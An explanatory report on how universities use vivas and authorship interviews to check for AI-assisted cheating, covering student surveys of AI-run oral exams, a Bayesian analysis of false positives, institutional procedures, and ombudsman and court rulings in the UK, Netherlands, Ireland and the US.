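Building the system took about 80 more hours, so the saving was small in the first term but should be much larger when the course runs again. The comparison also leaves out the time that human examiners would spend reading code, marking and arranging appointments. A department that cannot build such a system would have to buy one, and would still need staff to handle faults and appeals.

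### What do students think of them?

NYU surveyed its students after the examination but before they received their grades. Thirty replied in the first term and 32 in the second:

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Agreed that the questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| Agreed that it felt like a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| Found it more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
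| Would prefer a written examination in future | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer an AI oral in future | 13% | 25% |

Students' opinions improved after Ipeirotis and Rizakos changed the AI's voice and made it ask several questions together less often. But these were different students from the earlier group, and several things had changed at once, so the survey cannot show which change helped. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI less stressful than a typical examination. Other students thought it was unfair that the AI asked everyone different questions, and this complaint became more common in the second term. Students particularly liked being able to choose when to take the examination.

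Before trying either method, Bar-Ilan's students expected automatic tests of their code to reflect their understanding better than the AI examination would. Those who took the AI examination on the first exercise rated it lower afterwards than they had expected to. After the third exercise, when almost everyone took their second AI examination, students rated the AI examination more highly than they had beforehand.

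Only about half of those who took the third examination completed both surveys, and they had higher marks than the rest. They had also just received their grades, which may have improved their opinion of the system that awarded them. In the university's separate course evaluation, some students said the examinations were how universities should assess knowledge now that AI can write code. Several others objected that the examinations had removed an easy part of a demanding course. On each exercise, at least half the students had scored 100 under the automatic tests.

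## What does a poor viva prove about who did the work?

A poor viva makes it more likely that a student outsourced the work, because students who did so should fail more often than those who wrote their own. How much more likely depends on the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate, as the invented class of 200 showed. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, combines the three.

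In an invented example, examiners question 1,000 students, 100 of whom outsourced their work. The examiners flag 80% of those 100 and 10% of the 900 who did their own work, for a total of 80 + 90 = 170 students. Only 80 of the 170 (47%) outsourced their work.

The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a poor viva = odds before the viva × detection rate / false-positive rate.

Before the viva, the odds that a student had outsourced the work were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A poor viva multiplies those odds by 8 (80% divided by 10%), which makes them 8 to 9, the same as 80 students to 90.

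The false-positive rate may be higher than 10%, since about a third of the students in one Finnish programming exercise gave a wrong answer about their own code. If a third of the students who did their own work fail the viva, examiners flag about 380 students, and a poor viva raises the probability that a student outsourced the work from 10% to 21%. That might justify another conversation but not a penalty.

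### Why does earlier evidence change the result?

The same viva is much more convincing when staff already have good reason to suspect the student:

| Outsourced, out of 1,000 questioned | Genuine authors who fail | Students flagged | Share of those flagged who outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 170 | 47% |
| 100 | A third | 380 | 21% |
| 350 | 10% | 345 | 81% |
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 89% |
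| 500 | A third | 567 | 71% |

When more of the students have outsourced their work, the examiners meet fewer genuine authors to flag by mistake, but they are no better at judging answers.

The row with 350 shows what a marker's suspicion might add to the evidence from a poor viva. In the earlier example of a class where 8% had bought their essays, about 35% of trained markers' suspicions were correct. Among suspected students who then did poorly in a viva, 81% would have bought their essays.

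A good viva doesn't prove that a student did the work either. If half of the 1,000 students had outsourced their work, 550 would pass, and 100 of those (18%) would have outsourced it. That share would be higher if many of the students who outsourced had prepared well or had live AI coaching.

#### Counting the same weakness twice

The figure of 81% is right only if markers and viva examiners make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose the 170 students flagged in the whole class take a second viva. If the errors in the two vivas are unrelated, examiners flag 64 of the 80 who outsourced and 9 of the 90 genuine authors, so 88% of the students flagged again did outsource their work. But if the 90 genuine authors failed the first viva because they stammer or freeze under questioning, they may all fail again. If all 80 who outsourced also fail again, the share of flagged students who outsourced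 stays at 47%, after hours of extra staff time.

Pieces of evidence that look independent can have the same cause. For example, a student who writes slowly in a second language with a dictionary may produce prose that a detector flags. A tutor may notice that the student speaks less fluently than they write, and an examiner may find that they can't explain one of the words. A panel might count these as three pieces of evidence against the student, although the dictionary could account for all of them.

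The same software can also repeat a mistake. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a complaint from a student whose essay had been flagged. The student pointed out that the detector had also flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as free of AI. A panel that treated the second flag as confirmation of the first would have overstated the case. Dated drafts, a record of edits or a receipt from an essay-writing company would add more to the evidence from a poor viva, because nerves and weak spoken English don't affect them.

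### How do universities conduct authorship interviews?

Sotheby's Institute of Art in London has had a procedure for authorship interviews since 2018, based on one at the University of Manchester. The current version, *Viva Voce for Suspected Academic Malpractice* (2023), also covers AI. It allows a viva when a marker strongly suspects that the work is not the student's own but can find no textual evidence. The head of quality must approve the viva first.

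Imperial College London's *Authenticity Interview* guidance for student research projects lets examiners interview some students at random and others because something in their work needs clarifying. It tells students that an invitation does not imply suspicion. The interview lasts up to 30 minutes and may take place after the student has received a provisional mark.

In December 2025, Ireland's Higher Education Authority, the state regulator of universities and colleges, published a national framework, *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning* (O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues, 2025). It advises every institution to create an "oral assessment safeguard" that staff can use to check authorship on any course, and to give the outcome precedence over "any existing written artefacts".

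| | Sotheby's Institute | Imperial | Irish framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ten working days, in writing, with the reason | Not specified | Not specified |
| Materials | Student brings sources, notes and drafts | No notes, AI or other aids | Not specified |
| Examiners | Two academics, normally including the marker | One or more | Not specified |
| Record | Kept, with a copy for the student | Not specified | Not specified |
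| Standard of proof | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but must respect natural justice |
| If doubts remain | A tribunal hears the case | The provisional mark may change | The oral outcome takes precedence |
| Appeal | Not specified, but the student can put their case to the tribunal | Not specified | Not specified |

An institution's general misconduct rules may fill some of these gaps, but a student called to an interview still needs to know who will decide the case and how sure they have to be.

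Sotheby's Institute has the most protective procedure of the three. A student may bring a companion, who can observe but not take part, and the examiners must explain at the start that they suspect the student did not write the work. If they remain doubtful, they can't impose a penalty themselves unless the student admits a first offence in an essay, in which case they may order a rewrite with a capped mark.

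The procedure also has two weaknesses. First, it is meant for cases without direct evidence, so the tribunal may have little to consider except a marker's suspicion and the record of a poor viva. Second, it normally allows the viva to take place up to 30 days after the feedback deadline. If feedback is due three weeks after submission, a student could be questioned about an essay they handed in seven weeks earlier.

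Imperial's ban on notes makes memory more important, but its examiners compensate by avoiding questions about exact syntax or the details of other people's code. They ask about the overall approach, the choice of methods and how the parts fit together. Some students are called at random and others because their code matched a classmate's. If a student from each group gives an equally poor explanation, the one whose code matched is more likely to have outsourced the work, so examiners who draw the same conclusion about both are ignoring the match.

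#### What should "precedence" mean in Ireland?

The Irish recommendation that the oral outcome take precedence is clear if that outcome is a mark for understanding. A student who can't explain an essay on rent control gets a low mark for understanding it, however good the essay is. The recommendation is harder to defend if the outcome is a finding about authorship, because a ten-minute conversation could then outweigh months of dated drafts. O'Sullivan and colleagues probably did not intend that, since they also say that misconduct processes should rest on dialogue and evidence, and that AI detectors should not be decisive. According to The Irish Times' *Students suspected of AI misuse to face in-person interviews under new recommendations* (2025), cases can be difficult to resolve when the student denies wrongdoing. Giving the oral outcome precedence would end these disputes without making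 the examiner's inference any more accurate.

Staff at the University of Limerick found these problems when they tried to turn the recommendation into a policy. In *Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity* (2026), Benini, Kennedy and colleagues explain that they chose the name "live review" instead of "oral assessment" because they want the meeting to confirm who produced the work without marking it again. Examiners ask about the decisions the student made while writing, and may ask how the conclusion would change without a particular assumption, but may not introduce new questions about the topic.

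Benini and colleagues treat a gap between the written work and the spoken answers as meaningful only if it is "substantial and systematic", since many students write better than they speak. This should protect some genuine authors, although two examiners could easily disagree about what counts as substantial. Examiners may also learn little about authorship from the questions about changed assumptions, as in the web-page experiment by Balepur and colleagues. Benini and colleagues accept that a live review can't detect misconduct with certainty, and suggest that redesigning the assessment may be more robust.

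### What have ombudsmen and courts decided?

#### A poor viva on its own

The clearest decision on a viva is the OIA's, in a case from its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summaries. Turnitin had flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva. The university decided that the student had not shown that they understood the work well or had written it, and gave it a mark of zero. The student appealed, saying that they had forgotten details in the long gap since submission and had used Grammarly, a writing tool, believing that the rules allowed it.

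The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had not shared its evidence before the viva, and the examiners had asked about the subject without letting the student explain how they had worked on the assignment. By relying on the viva alone, the university had also not considered all the information it needed. The OIA recommended that the university reconsider the case, but did not decide whether the student had used AI to write the coursework.

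The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which must show that misconduct was more likely than not. Sotheby's Institute asks students to "demonstrate" that the work is theirs, and a procedure like that can easily reverse the burden. The note also tells universities to take account of how long ago the student did the work, to ask for notes and drafts, and to consider whether the student's disability or second language has influenced the suspicion.

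An examination appeals board at Saxion, a Dutch university of applied sciences, reached a similar result in a case of suspected copying. The student's report resembled a classmate's in several sentences and in its paragraphing, and the two reference lists had the same sources in the same order. At an interview, the student could not give the examination committee a convincing explanation. The board nevertheless annulled the committee's decision (Saxion, 2024). The whole class had worked on the same case, and the committee had not shown whether other students' reports used similar wording, so it did not know how often independent work would look this similar. The board could not rule out that the student had had help, but gave them the benefit of the doubt.

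#### A poor explanation alongside other evidence

In March 2026, a board at Maastricht University upheld a finding against a law student who denied using AI. Turnitin had put the probability of AI use in the student's paper at 100%. Tutors thought the paper was far better than the student's spoken English, and the student could not explain some of its central concepts. The student blamed stress and the fact that more than a month had passed between the assignment and the first conversation, and said they had used a dictionary for the words they couldn't explain.

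Maastricht University (2026) held that the detector's score could not decide the case by itself, even at 100%. It accepted that the delay might explain why the student could not repeat exact wording, but not why they could not explain the main ideas. That distinction fits evidence that people remember the gist of a text longer than its wording. The board also thought the differences between the written and spoken work were too fundamental for stress or language to explain. It concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that the student had used AI without permission.

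"Beyond reasonable doubt" is a demanding standard, and it is debatable whether the evidence met it. The gap in fluency and the poor explanation could both have come from difficulty speaking English under pressure, so they are not fully independent evidence. Students also sometimes misunderstand central parts of work they wrote themselves. Even in the favourable example where half the students had outsourced their work, 11% of those the examiners flagged were innocent. Courts don't usually attach a percentage to "beyond reasonable doubt", but few people would be comfortable with that error rate.

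#### Drafts and admissions

In summer 2026, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, decided three AI cases, and notes and drafts determined the outcome of two. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* describes a Groningen student whose thesis had false entries in its reference list. The student said that ChatGPT had introduced the errors while reorganising the list, and the student had an earlier version without them. The university thought three other references were invented, but the judge found a matching source for each online and cleared the student.

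In another case, a Maastricht student blamed similar errors on a poor internet connection and incomplete notes, and submitted the notes as proof. The judge could not find the errors in the notes and upheld the finding of fraud. Neither ruling depended on a viva, but both show how an investigator can test a student's explanation instead of judging how convincingly the student gives it.

An admission during a viva is much stronger evidence than a weak answer. In one complaint to the OIA, a student had told examiners that they used AI to help write their dissertation, which they had not declared. The university also considered the student's draft notes and their written and spoken responses to the allegation. The student was disappointed to get no credit for being honest, but the OIA found the mark of zero proportionate and rejected the complaint.

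However, the university must report the admission accurately. In another case, a panel claimed that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had only described using Google to look up synonyms. Without the transcript, the student would have had little chance of disproving the supposed admission. The panel had also not looked at notes or drafts, although the university's procedures called for them. The OIA asked the university to reconsider the AI allegation, but accepted its separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

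#### Notice and a chance to respond

Students also need to see the evidence early enough to answer it. In 2025, another case before Saxion's board concerned three reports that overlapped with a classmate's. The examination committee had shown the student the marked passages at the interview, and said that the student had not seemed interested in them. The board annulled the decision because the committee should have sent the documents without being asked. It did not consider whether the student had copied (Saxion, 2025).

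A New York court ordered Adelphi University to expunge a finding of AI use against a first-year student because the process had been unfair, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* (2026). The student was in a programme for students with autism, and Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100%.

The University of Minnesota won a case over its expulsion of a doctoral student accused of using AI in an examination that prohibited it. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the student had months of notice and a formal hearing, at which both sides questioned witnesses. The hearing panel found it more likely than not that the student had used AI, citing irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. It did not rely on AI detectors.

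The Minnesota Court of Appeals asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's decision, which is an easier test to meet than proving the case again. A ruling like this doesn't confirm that the student cheated, just as a successful complaint about procedure doesn't show that a student did the work. The published decisions are a good guide to fair process, but they don't show how often authorship interviews reach the right answer.

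Process matters so much because the penalties can be severe. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 formal cases in 2024/25, 12 of which the university found proven. Five students had to resubmit work for a module and still received a module mark of zero, three received zero for the whole academic year, and one was expelled. The figures don't show how many of the 14 cases involved an interview.

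### Could universities mark the explanation and leave authorship alone?

A university can avoid most of these disputes by marking what students can explain and drawing no conclusion about who did the work. Phillip Dawson of Deakin University has argued for putting validity ahead of catching cheats. In the university's *How to avoid plagiarism*, he says the core question is how universities can be sure that students can do what the university says they can. On this view, cheating matters mainly because it makes marks misleading, and a mark can be misleading even if nobody cheated.

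An examiner who grades the viva as part of the mark needs much less evidence than one who uses it to decide authorship, because they only have to judge the explanation they heard. A mistake also does less harm. If a viva counts for 30% of the grade and a nervous student scores 40 instead of 65, the student loses 7.5 marks overall. In an authorship interview, the same performance could contribute to a zero.

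The approach works only if the viva is part of the assessment for everyone, with criteria that students know in advance. If staff question only the students they suspect and then lower their marks, they penalise them without having to prove misconduct. Imperial's interviews and the Irish safeguard both carry this risk, because either can change the result of a student staff have singled out.

#### Does it punish nerves?

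Some students would still lose marks because they are anxious or speak slowly, and 7.5 marks can be the difference between two classes of degree. Dawson acknowledges that vivas may not be inclusive, and points out that an assessment that excludes people is worse at judging what they can do. Anyone who defends vivas on grounds of validity therefore has a reason to make them more inclusive. Natasha Abrahart's case shows that a viva can do serious harm even when nobody suspects the student of cheating.

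In guidance that accompanies the Irish framework, O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend equivalent alternatives for students who struggle to speak because of a documented condition. They suggest spreading short defences, of perhaps ten minutes each, over the semester, which gives a student who freezes once another chance. They also say the defence should carry a significant share of the marks, which would be hard to justify for a single ten-minute viva.

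#### Does it excuse deceit?

A student who buys an essay, studies it and explains it well would get the same viva mark as a classmate who spent three weeks writing one. Honest students could reasonably resent that. Some degrees also have to certify more than knowledge. The Maastricht board noted that sanctions for fraud are partly meant to teach students professional standards of conduct, and the Minnesota panel stressed that doctoral research depends on trust.

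A university that marks explanations can still open a misconduct case when it has evidence from outside the viva, such as an invoice, an admission or a file history that the student can't account for. It would give up only the cases that rest mainly on a poor explanation, which are the most likely to be wrong. Some students who outsourced their work would escape punishment, though those who explained it badly would still lose marks.

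#### Does it miss skills such as writing?

Explaining an argument aloud is a different skill from building one over 3,000 words. If most of the marks moved to the viva, students would have less reason to learn to write, and a degree would be weaker evidence that they could. O'Sullivan and colleagues think that written assessment is still valuable for developing and judging sustained argument, but that no unsupervised written work can fully resist AI. Benini and colleagues note that many academics want to keep written assignments because students learn by drafting and revising.

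If a university wants to certify that students can write, it has to watch each of them write something. Students could spend two hours in a supervised room responding to a source they have not seen before. This would test whether they can organise an argument and put it clearly, but not whether they can research a long essay and revise it over several weeks. For that, a department could keep the take-home essay, give feedback on successive drafts and let the final version count for fewer marks, accepting that it can't be certain who wrote it.
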